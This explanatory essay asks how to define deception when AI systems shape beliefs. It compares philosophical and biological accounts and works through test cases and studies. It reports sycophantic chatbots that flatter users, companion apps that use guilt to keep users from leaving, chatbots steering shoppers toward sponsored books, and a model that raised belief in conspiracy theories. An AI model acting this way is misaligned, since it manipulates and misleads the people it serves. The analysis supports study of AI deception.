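# What counts as deceit when AI systems change what people believe and do

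## Lying, deception, manipulation, and the cases that fit none of them easily

Deceit, or deception, ordinarily means getting someone to believe something false. People developed the concept for dealing with one another. A human deceiver has beliefs, has some idea of what the other person believes, and wants to change it. Chatbots, recommender systems and navigation apps now also change what people believe, buy and do. They can do so without making a false statement, and often without anyone having plainly meant to mislead. Philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether such influence is deceit and what test should decide.

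A user tells a companion app (a chatbot marketed as a friend or partner) that it is time to head out. The app answers, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," and the user stays to find out what it is. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user with six such apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of the farewells, the app used one of six tactics to prolong the conversation, including guilt ("You're leaving already?") and hints at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised activity after the goodbye as much as fourteenfold, and the people who stayed did so more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment. The app's reply in the first example kept the user from leaving as planned, though nothing in it is false, except perhaps the word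 "want".

### The ordinary terms

A *lie*, on the definition philosophers most widely accept, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to someone else, intending that person to believe it. Suppose Sophie thinks she has homework today but tells Nicole she has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) counts this as a lie even if Nicole doesn't believe her. It would still be a lie if the teacher had cancelled the homework without Sophie's knowledge, because the definition depends on what the speaker believes. Some philosophers don't require the speaker to intend to be believed, and say that a guilty witness who denies everything despite overwhelming evidence is lying although he expects to convince nobody.

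*Misleading* is a much broader notion. It covers moving someone toward a false or less accurate belief by any means, on purpose or not. For example, Steffi misleads Paul by accident when she tells him about a Friday talk on "Lewis and the Christians." She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis.

On the traditional definition, to *deceive* someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers reject the requirement of intention because they hold that people can deceive inadvertently. Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed, so Sophie can lie to Nicole without deceiving her.

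The definition does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a remark a *palter*. In Kant's example, someone says nothing but packs a bag as if for a holiday, in order to catch a thief.

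The philosopher Thomas Carson loosened the traditional definition of deception in two ways that will matter for machines. In one version, the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the falsehood is true, and need not believe that it is false. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and who persuades a friend that it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous. In another version, it is enough to make someone keep a false belief that they would otherwise have given up.

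Deceiving people also differs from keeping them ignorant. Someone who hides a newspaper page so that a friend will not learn of a distant earthquake leaves the friend ignorant but not mistaken. The distinction is not perfectly clear, however. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, quotes Carson's view that withholding information can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it.

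That leaves *rational persuasion* and *manipulation*, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to take a drug. If she gives him reasons and evidence, and he weighs them and agrees, she has persuaded him rationally. If she forces the drug on him, she has coerced him. But she might also let him see that a refusal will upset her, so that he gives in, unconvinced, to stay on good terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) traces the example to the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who called this third approach, which falls between the other two, manipulation. It can work without the patient believing anything false.

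Manipulation is influence on belief, feeling or choice that is neither force nor rational persuasion. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2017) calls this perhaps the most widely used definition, but also a crude one. Feelings affect what anyone counts as a good reason, and persuasion outside logic and mathematics may never be purely rational. Theorists also disagree about whether deception is a kind of manipulation, manipulation is a kind of deception, or neither.

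### Six test cases

The following cases are deliberately simple. Any account of AI deceit has to give some verdict on each of them.

1. *Cited error.* A user asks a chatbot whether there is a seahorse emoji in Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers and phones. There is none, but forum posts in the chatbot's training data claim that there is. The chatbot answers yes, links to one of the posts, and the user believes it.
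2. *Selective truth.* A language model writes a separate message for each of a million people. Every statement in every message is true, and the model has picked, out of all the relevant facts, the ones most likely to persuade that reader.
3. *Steered route.* A driver follows a navigation app without checking it. The app sends the driver home past a particular billboard.
4. *Agreeable assistant.* A user describes a business plan to a chatbot, which calls it sound. A second user thinks the same plan hopeless, and the chatbot agrees with that too.
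5. *Shifted taste.* A video service's recommender keeps offering whatever holds a viewer's attention. After a year the viewer wants a kind of video that had no appeal at the start.
6. *Caring companion.* A companion chatbot sends a lonely user messages such as "I exist solely for you". The user knows that it is software and feels loved all the same.

Each case lacks at least one part of the traditional definition, or at any rate leaves it in doubt.

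In Cited error, a chatbot repeats a source's false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, but it does not disbelieve the claim. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026), the draft paper that presents the case, supposes that the model represents the emoji's existence as true in the same way that it represents Paris as the capital of France. A person in that position would have made a mistake, like the paper's example of a woman who insists that it is Tuesday and shows a friend her phone as proof, when the phone has the wrong date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a similar line between "accidental" errors and "deliberate" dishonesty in AI systems, and reports that the most advanced models now hallucinate, or make things up, less than they did. That trend helps only so much here, because the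 chatbot's claim is not quite a hallucination but an accurate report of what a false source says.

Selective truth could still involve deception even though every sentence in it is true, since Mary's remark about Valentino was true as well. It is less clear that anyone intends to deceive. Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) describes a hypothetical political campaign that has a language model write and send individual text messages, some of them misleading, though no one on the staff knows or intends this. There may also be no false belief. A buyer who hears that a car won a safety award, but not that a rival car won a more credible one, might merely be ignorant.

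True facts can move people toward falsehoods, although the best experiment on this is not a clean test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The researchers' automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Belief in them rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by about 4.6 points. But the fact-check rated around 6% of the model's checkable claims false even under that instruction, so a few untruths may have contributed to the rise. The experiment also involved an intention to persuade, which the experimenters supplied.

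The steered route case may involve no false belief. If the road past the billboard is as quick as any other, a driver who thinks "this is a good way home" is right, but does not know why the app chose it. If the road is slower, the driver probably does believe something false, and the question is whether anyone intended that belief or only wanted the car to pass the sign.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, having secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people picked one, which is about what chance predicts. When a chatbot showed them first and described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, so position alone had little effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure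 rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias. The chatbot rarely fabricated anything outright. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when it hedged about the other books or described them flatly, though this is only a correlation, as the researchers did not vary the tactics one by one. Because sponsorship was random, it did not make a book a better match, and shoppers who came away thinking the sponsored title was the best had been given little reason to think so, but it is hard to call such a belief false when the books are novels.

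The Agreeable assistant mostly repeats users' own opinions back to them. This gives them no new false beliefs, but it may sustain false ones they already hold, which can count as deception on Carson's amended definition but not on the traditional wording. An intention to deceive is harder to establish. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*, and Thormann points out that it may arise simply because models get bad ratings in training when they contradict users. A model trained this way need not aim to make users believe anything in particular.

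The definition does not apply to Shifted taste, because a wish to watch more of something is neither true nor false. A system can change that wish completely without causing a false belief. Complaints about shaping people's desires are older than recommender systems. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and compared its target to a man beset by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next.

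De Freitas and colleagues give the Caring companion's line about existing solely for the user as an example of the genre. The case puts all three parts in doubt. The chatbot could disbelieve its own words only if it had some view about whether it has feelings. The user would be deceived only if they believed that it does, and this user would deny believing that. The company earns more from longer conversations, but it could want people to stay without intending them to believe a falsehood.

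### Why the norms for people may not carry over

Tarsney argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than people apply to each other. He thinks it would be a mistake to apply the human concept only where it fits and leave the other cases alone.

The first is that the ordinary concept depends on mental states, and philosophers disagree about whether present AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all. Even if they agreed that these systems do, someone would still have to work out *which* beliefs and intentions a given system has. People do this with one another using inborn capacities, introspection and thousands of years of accumulated lore about human psychology, but they have none of these advantages with AI systems. Sometimes it is enough to look at the intentions of the person using the system. A scammer who uses a language model to write fraudulent emails intends to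 deceive, and prosecutors can treat the emails as the scammer's own work. But when a model invents a slander about a real person, there may be nobody who intended it.

Later research gives this reason some support. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds that what a language model seems to believe is far less stable than what a person or an animal believes. It changes easily with context, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Some evidence against the reason comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Some researchers regard the patterns that probes pick up as candidates for beliefs, but whether they are beliefs is disputed. Tarsney himself expected progress on beliefs and thought desires and intentions were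 the harder problem.

His second reason is that deception by AI systems may do more harm than deception by humans. People tolerate a good deal of mild deception from each other. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whatever she privately thinks, and advertisers show their products in the best light. Societies can tolerate this because people expect it and adjust for it, and because humans are roughly equally clever, so nobody gets very far on carefully chosen truths alone. Tarsney remarks that it is much easier to take someone's life savings with outright falsehoods than with ordinary marketing. Both conditions may fail with AI systems, which can write personal messages to millions of people at once and may become skilled enough to mislead badly without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust them as blindly as Tarsney says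 he trusts his navigation app.

The evidence for scale is strong. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. The evidence for skill at *mild* misleading is more mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an average persuasive effect of 9.4 percentage points across the AI conversations it tested, and an estimated 15.9 points for a system designed to persuade as much as possible. These effects are large, but designing for persuasion also tended to increase inaccurate claims, so they do not show how persuasive a scrupulously accurate system could be. In the conspiracy experiments, the instruction to stay truthful removed roughly two-thirds of the effect. Those experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well persuade more effectively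 with true material. Even an effect of four or five points would matter a great deal if it reached hundreds of millions of people.

Opposing advertisers cancel each other out to some extent. Tarsney argues that we can't count on rival AI persuaders to do the same, because AI capabilities are advancing so quickly that a party could gain a real advantage in an election by getting the newest system a few months before its opponent.

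His two reasons support slightly different conclusions. Doubt about machine minds is a reason to want a test that does not depend on them, but such a test could be lenient or strict. The case for strictness rests on scale and skill, and on a point Tarsney takes from Owain Evans and colleagues (2021). They suggest that strict rules nobody could enforce on people might be enforceable on AI systems, because developers can monitor those systems more closely and cheaply. Someone who expects people to learn to discount chatbots, as they learned to discount advertisements, could accept the doubt about minds and still see no need for a higher standard.

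## Deceit as intentional misleading

The traditional definition of deceit includes an intention to mislead, and its defenders think the concept becomes far too broad without one. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception, considers a dictionary definition that leaves intention out, "to cause to believe what is false." Under this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. Steffi also deceives Paul if she honestly but wrongly tells him that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that Steffi deceives Paul. Carson, Jennifer Saul and many others disagree, and would say that she only misled him.

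### The case for intention

Intention separates deceit from accident. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to tell the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't tell the user, which looks just like deceit. But the second toss does not depend on the first or on the user, so the system does not stay silent because of what the user will then believe. Weighting the coins could make this outcome more common without making the system more deceptive. The rules for grading real outputs in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) similarly exclude miscalculations, misread options and unsupported inferences, and treat a contradiction alone as too little evidence of deceit.

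Intention also bears on blame. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's 2010 book of that name, quotes his view that what matters morally about deception is that someone causes false beliefs intentionally. Carson thinks deception generally harms people because false beliefs keep them from pursuing their own ends effectively. An honest mistake can do the same harm, so harm alone does not explain why people resent a deceiver more than someone who makes a mistake. Someone who misses a train because a friend misremembered the time has less to resent than someone whose friend wanted them to miss it and used their trust against them.

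We should expect someone who is trying to produce a particular false belief to adapt their methods to what the victim knows and how the victim reasons. A swindler who learns that the next victim is an accountant, for example, will prepare better-looking accounts. An opossum that plays dead whenever a predator comes near may fool the predator, but it makes no such adjustments. A deceiver is also likely to try something else when the first story fails, whereas a person who was merely wrong will usually stop when corrected.

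Applying any of this to machines requires some account of what a machine believes and intends. Talking only about outputs is unlikely to avoid the question, because calling an agent deceptive already describes it in terms of intentions, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out. Two recent proposals keep the structure of the traditional definition but replace human beliefs and intentions with less demanding conditions.

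### Belief and intention in a causal game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from Carson's looser version of the definition, in which the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the falsehood is true. It then defines belief and intention by how an agent behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed *structural causal games* in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by adding players to an ordinary causal model. A causal model is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others, and one can use it to work out what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable. A game adds decision variables, whose values stay open until an agent chooses a rule for setting them, and utility variables, which record how well each agent does. One can then ask, for instance, what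 a player would have done had it known something it did not.

Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows which it is, but its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or holds back. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target holds back. It also scores 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

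Suppose the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The signaller's scores are then as follows.

| Signaller's type | If it defends (no attack follows) | If it retreats (an attack follows) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Weak | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both types do better by defending, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence and should still put the chance that the other player is strong at 0.9. It earns 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

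On this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. Philosophers call the first condition *acceptance*, and distinguish it from belief in the fuller sense. The target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak. So it believes that the signaller is strong, although this is false in one game out of ten and a careful observer in its place would be only 90% sure.

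On the same approach, an agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for choosing as it did. The test is whether it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been achieved. Always defending earns the signaller an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak earns only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because retreating brings on an attack. If the target would never attack, whatever it saw, the honest policy would earn 3 and be the better choice. The signaller therefore bluffed to prevent an attack.

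With these pieces in place, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

The weak signaller deceives the target by defending, without making any statement. It meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not indicate that it believes it is strong.

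The definition also correctly excludes accidents. If one submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield to another and noise garbles the message, the sender meant to influence the other submarine's course but not to cause a false belief. A tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate will occasionally call a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call but also believes it, so the third condition is not met.

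That third condition also has an odd result. A strong signaller defends whatever its type, so by the same reasoning it does not believe that it is strong either, even if it is a general who has just counted his own troops. This does no harm here, because the target's belief is then true and there is no deception. But a system that makes the same claim whatever the facts will always count as not believing it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises a fuller version of the definition and says that in such cases behaviour does not identify the agent's belief. If an unidentifiable belief is treated as an absent one, the condition covers people who don't care whether what they say is true, and it may also cover a few who do.

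### Means, side effects and a test on GPT-4

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, building on work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, assumed that an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows why this definition needed repair. Suppose a video recommender scores a point whenever the viewer watches, and the viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The sleeping viewer is the recommender's best outcome, so the definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, which is the one case where its choices make no difference.

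Under their replacement, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not have set the fire if he could have had the money without it. He did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would, because a guarantee that it would be destroyed anyway would not have changed his mind.

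The test seems to give the same result for Carson's best-known example of lying without intending to deceive. A witness to a murder testifies that he did not see it, because he fears that the defendant will kill him. He needs to say the words, but he doesn't need the jury to believe them. Even if the jury were certain to believe that he saw nothing, no matter what he said, telling the truth would still put his life at risk. Their false belief is a side effect, as in the case of Alice's car. Many people would surely think that the witness still deceives the jury, and anyone who does has a reason to think that the test is too narrow.

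The test covers more than it seems to in another respect, because an agent also intends the means to its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and work the espresso machine, since it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. A system whose only goal is sales can therefore intend to create false beliefs, if that is how it makes the sales.

Ward and colleagues tried a behavioural version of the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Because its answer changed once help was certain, the test implies that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

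The test gave a more doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. The model translated them, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. It is much more likely that the extra sentence either made the model recognise what the instructions were for or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. An experimenter usually has to add words to vary one fact for a language model, and those words can change more than that fact. The same problem will affect any attempt to test whether a chatbot intended to cause a false belief by telling it that the user already holds that belief.

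### Generalised beliefs and desires

Thormann looks for the deceiver's states inside the system. He defines *generalised* beliefs and desires, or g-beliefs and g-desires, which are meant to be easy enough to have that people who disagree about machine minds can agree on them. They don't require consciousness, or even a mind. A pair of states counts as a g-belief and a g-desire if it meets two conditions:

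1. Together, the states have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about the desired thing if the believed thing is true.
2. Each state can vary while the other stays the same, and varying either one leads to different behaviour.

"Function" here means the job that explains why the states exist. Either a designer put them there to do it, or training kept them because they did it. The states can therefore malfunction, and a g-belief can be false.

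A table shows why the second condition is needed. Someone could say that a table believes four legs are stable and desires people to sit at it. If affecting the world counts as behaviour, the table might pass the first condition, since its stable legs do lead people to sit there. But if it desired to be left alone instead, it could not take off a leg to keep people away. Thormann thinks some animal alarm calls fail for a similar reason. The call combines the information that a predator is near with the instruction to flee, and the same stimulus always produces the same response.

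A thermostat passes this test. It has a reading and a target, and each can change without the other. If the reading is 18 degrees and the target is 20, it turns the heating on. If the reading rises to 22, it turns the heating off, but if the target also rises to 24, it turns the heating back on. The thermostat g-believes that the temperature matches its reading and g-desires that it match its target. It can have no other g-beliefs or g-desires, including any about what others believe.

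That is why a thermostat cannot deceive. On Thormann's definition, a system *strategically deceives* another agent if:

1. its behaviour causes the agent to g-believe something false, or prevents the agent from coming to g-believe the truth;
2. the system g-believes that the thing is false;
3. the behaviour results from a g-desire that the agent g-believe the falsehood (or fail to g-believe the truth), combined with a g-belief that this behaviour will have that effect.

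When the victim is human, ordinary beliefs can replace g-beliefs. A deceiver does not need broad abilities. Thormann imagines a game-playing system that could deceive only its opponents in that game. It has learned to track what each move will make an opponent believe, and it chooses misleading moves when the opponent's mistake improves its chances of winning.

This definition of strategic deception is stricter than the causal-game definition about what the deceiver believes. A man who persuades a friend that a bridge is safe, when he has no idea whether it is, does not strategically deceive her, because he doesn't believe it is unsafe. The definition is looser about the effect on the victim, since preventing someone from learning the truth is enough. Mahon would call some of those cases "keeping a person in the dark" rather than deception.

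Thormann's main argument for requiring g-beliefs and g-desires is that a system probably needs them to adapt what it says to its listener. A system that can strategically deceive can keep track of what its listener already believes and what evidence the listener has, and choose its words accordingly. For a system that only produces misleading statements now and then to do this reliably, information about the listener would have to pass through its internal states to its outputs. It would be a remarkable coincidence if states so useful for this task had not been selected for it, and if they had, they would be g-beliefs and g-desires. A system without them is likely to be limited to reflexes and scattered falsehoods.

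Tarsney objects that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Thormann agrees, but replies that looking for strategic deception identifies the dangerous systems with fewer false alarms.

That reply seems right about scattered falsehoods but less convincing about persuasion. A system could adapt closely to each person by tracking what makes that person click, buy or vote, without representing what the person believes. It would have g-desires about behaviour but none about belief, so it would not count as a strategic deceiver, yet it might be as flexible as one and leave as many people misinformed. Thormann's argument shows that skilled influence needs some internal model of the person, but not that the model has to be about beliefs.

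He says that the definition is inadequate for humans and for any AI system with genuine beliefs and intentions, and he allows that a system that does not meet it may still deceive in some minimal sense. Whether current models have the required states is an open empirical question.

### What happens to the test cases

Cited error involves no deceit on either definition. The chatbot represents the seahorse emoji as real, and if it also offers to put one in a message, it is acting as though the emoji exists. Shifted taste, as it stands, involves no deceit either. Ward and colleagues' recommender intends the viewer to watch, since any other programme would serve equally well if viewing were guaranteed, but their example contains no false belief that the recommender could intend.

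Whether selecting true facts counts as intentional misleading depends on how the messages persuade. Suppose a misleading impression wins the reader over, and the system picks its facts to create that impression. The system then intends the impression as a means, just as the coffee robot intends to get the beans, even if every sentence is true. If the system has learned only that certain facts go with certain votes, the impression may be a by-product that it neither intends nor represents.

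The two definitions can classify the Agreeable assistant differently. It endorses the plan to one user and dismisses it to another, so its answers don't depend on whether the plan is good, and on the causal-game definition it believes neither answer. If the plan is in fact bad and the assistant flatters the first user to get them to act on it or to give the assistant a high rating, that case begins to look like deceit. Thormann would not call it deceit if the flattery is only a trained reflex, because the assistant then has no desire that the user believe anything. He suggests that a chatbot trained to please might acquire the false g-belief that all its users' ideas are brilliant, which would make it a sincere flatterer. But the Agreeable assistant also agrees with the pessimist, so to be sincere with both users it would have to change its belief about the plan from one to the other.

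In the two remaining cases, people are more plausible deceivers than the software. A navigation app that sends a driver past a billboard may only be following a rule about billboards, but the person who wrote the rule may know that drivers assume the app shows them the quickest way, and may be relying on that assumption. In Caring companion, someone at the company may have written or approved "I exist solely for you" hoping that lonely users would take it literally. The user in that case does not believe that the software has feelings, so on the traditional definition any such attempt to deceive has failed, though it may have kept the user talking.

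Shkolnikov compares a system of this sort to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Likewise, he says, when someone uses a language model to commit fraud, the deceptive aim belongs to the user unless the model itself chooses misleading words for their effect. Starace and colleagues look for intention at the design stage. They count an outcome as intended if developers built the algorithm in a certain way to produce it, and hold the developers responsible for that outcome.

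### Harm without a deceiver

In Tarsney's example of the campaign text messages, however, nobody on the staff intends to mislead anyone. If the model doesn't intend it either, many voters may have acquired false beliefs without anyone deceiving them. Critics of the intention account think it leaves a serious harm without a name. They also worry that it makes deceit too hard to detect, because investigators can see a system's outputs and effects much more easily than its aims. *AI Deception* (2025) therefore asks only whether a system's signals systematically produce false beliefs that lead people to act in its favour. It accepts, however, that intention remains essential where a model's reasoning suggests a deliberate strategy.

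Defenders can reply that "deceit" was never meant to cover every way of leaving people worse informed. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson distinguishes it from misleading, withholding information, spin, half-truths, and what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Bullshit describes the Agreeable assistant fairly well. The seahorse emoji is an error. A campaign that sends a million messages without checking any of them is negligent, and a company that uses guilt to keep people from logging off is manipulating them whether or not they believe anything false. These problems also have different remedies. Better sources would correct the error, and checking would help with the negligence, but neither would stop someone who intends to mislead.

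This answers the complaint about names well, but it is less useful as a guide to what to do about machines. Negligence requires someone who should have taken more care, and with a new kind of system it may be unclear who that was or how much care would have been enough. "Error" is a poor description of a falsehood that persists because it is rewarded. If a chatbot tells people their business plans are sound because such answers received high ratings in training, giving it better information about business plans may not change what it tells them.

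## Deceit as behaviour whose function is to mislead

Biologists have long studied false signals that persist because they benefit the sender. Males of the firefly genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over meadows, and females on the ground flash back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the reply and eat the males that come down to mate. The non-venomous western hog-nosed snake behaves like a venomous one to deter predators. If that fails, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay.

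Biologists call some fireflies deceptive, though nobody needs to suppose that a firefly has intentions about what a male will believe. On the intention account, this stretches the word. Defenders of the function account think the biologists are right, because they hold that behaviour is deceptive when its *function* is to mislead, meaning that evolution, learning or a designer selected or kept it because it misleads. If so, we may be able to tell whether a chatbot deceives people without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

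### Signals that misinform

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential version of this idea in 2010. If a sender systematically sends misinformation and gains by it at the receiver's expense, Skyrms would "not shrink from following the biological literature in calling it deception" (quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, 2020). The word "systematically" excludes accidents. A capuchin monkey that gives the alarm because it mistakes a shadow for a predator has misled its group, but the mistake doesn't make another one more likely. Low-ranking capuchins also give the alarm when there is no predator, and these false alarms continue because they distract the dominant monkeys and leave more food for the caller.

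The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki do not require the receiver to lose anything. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, set out their definition, on which a signal is deceptive if:

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
3. X is not the case.

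For the firefly, Y is the flash and X is the presence of a *Photinus* female. This works well as long as we know what the flash means. But predators send it too, so someone could say it means "mate or predator", in which case the predator's flash is true.

Skyrms works with probabilities instead. On his measure, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, present it, the information that a signal carries about a state of the world is

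log₂ (probability of the state given the signal ÷ probability of the state before the signal).

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state less likely or a false one more likely. Checking for the second condition is enough, because probabilities add up to one, so a signal that makes the true state less likely must make some false state more likely.

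An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is to get right. Suppose a patch of grass holds a mate with probability 0.10, a predator with probability 0.02, and nothing with probability 0.88. Mates and predators always flash, and empty grass never does. A male therefore sees a flash with probability 0.12, and the probability that it comes from a mate is 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.83.

| What is in the grass | Before the flash | After the flash | Information (bits) |
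|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.10 | 0.83 | +3.06 |
| Predator | 0.02 | 0.17 | +3.06 |
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0 | ruled out |

Suppose the flash came from a predator. The male now thinks a mate is much more likely, which is a mistake. He also thinks a predator is much more likely, which is correct. Both probabilities have gone up by the same factor.

If misinformation had to make the true state less likely, the predator's flash, the textbook case of animal deception, would not count. Skyrms's definition includes it because the flash makes a false state more likely. But the definition also counts an honest flash from a real mate as misinformation, since that flash raises the probability of a predator from 0.02 to 0.17. Scoring the male's beliefs as a whole doesn't help either. A common method adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, so a lower total is better. When a predator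 flashes, the male's total falls from 1.74 to 1.39, because he had been nearly sure that the grass was empty. By that measure he is better informed, even though the flash may get him killed.

The narrower problem with the predator's flash is that it makes one false possibility likely enough for the male to act on, and the predator benefits when he does. The notion of misinformation cannot distinguish the two flashes. Skyrms's full definition classifies both correctly because it also includes conditions about gain and loss, and only the predator's flash works against the male.

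Flying down may be a good policy for the male. Five flashes in six come from mates, so if mating is a gain of 1 and death a loss of less than 5, he gains on average by flying down. A signal can be reliable in general and still deceptive on a particular occasion. The predator depends on the signal's general reliability, because males would do better to stay away if most flashes came from predators.

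### Exploiting a useful response

Jonathan Birch's 2019 account centres on exploitation. On this account, a deceptive signal makes a situation other than the actual one seem more likely, and so triggers a response that would benefit the receiver in that other situation. The sender must also send the signal as part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of what such responses yield.

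This directly distinguishes a predator's flash from a mate's. Males fly down to a flash because doing so benefits them when a mate is there. A predator that flashes exploits this habit, whereas a mate doesn't, because the male is then in the situation the habit exists for. This also excludes accidents, such as a monkey giving an alarm call because a shadow frightened it, since the monkey has no strategy of giving false alarms.

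### Function without benefit

Artiga and Paternotte think that definitions based on signals and payoffs leave out too much. A sea dragon, a fish that looks like seaweed, is deceptive, but it is odd to say that it signals anything to its predators. Animals usually respond to a signal because they have evolved to do so, whereas camouflage works best when predators don't respond. People can also deceive without signalling, for example by faking a limp.

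On this view, deceit also doesn't require the victim to lose or the deceiver to gain. A bird with plenty of other food loses little by overlooking a stick insect. A chimpanzee called Yeroen, who had hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, limped only when Nikkie was around. Biologists can recognise that as deception without knowing whether it harmed Nikkie. The deceiver need not gain either, since people tell white lies. In an experiment by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy, a fair number of participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot.

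Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives at its own expense, so they constructed hypothetical cases. In one, a few monkeys become able to spot an elusive predator and warn the others with the call they already use for a different predator. The call draws attention to the caller, and the group flees in a way that suits the wrong predator but is still better than staying put. This example is less convincing than the white lies because, as they acknowledge, one could also say that the call has come to mean "one of these two predators is near".

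But payoffs were what distinguished deception from error, and anyone who drops them needs another way to do so. Artiga and Paternotte hold every definition to an *error condition*, which is that it must not count honest mistakes as deception. They meet it by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is its function. A state or behaviour is deceptive, on their definition, if:

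1. it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping a particular piece of information from them;
2. it does so.

A sincere but mistaken alarm call doesn't meet the first condition. Monkeys give alarm calls because the calls have been accurate often enough to be worth heeding, so their function is to inform, even when a particular call is wrong. An unsuccessful trick doesn't meet the second condition because it misleads no one.

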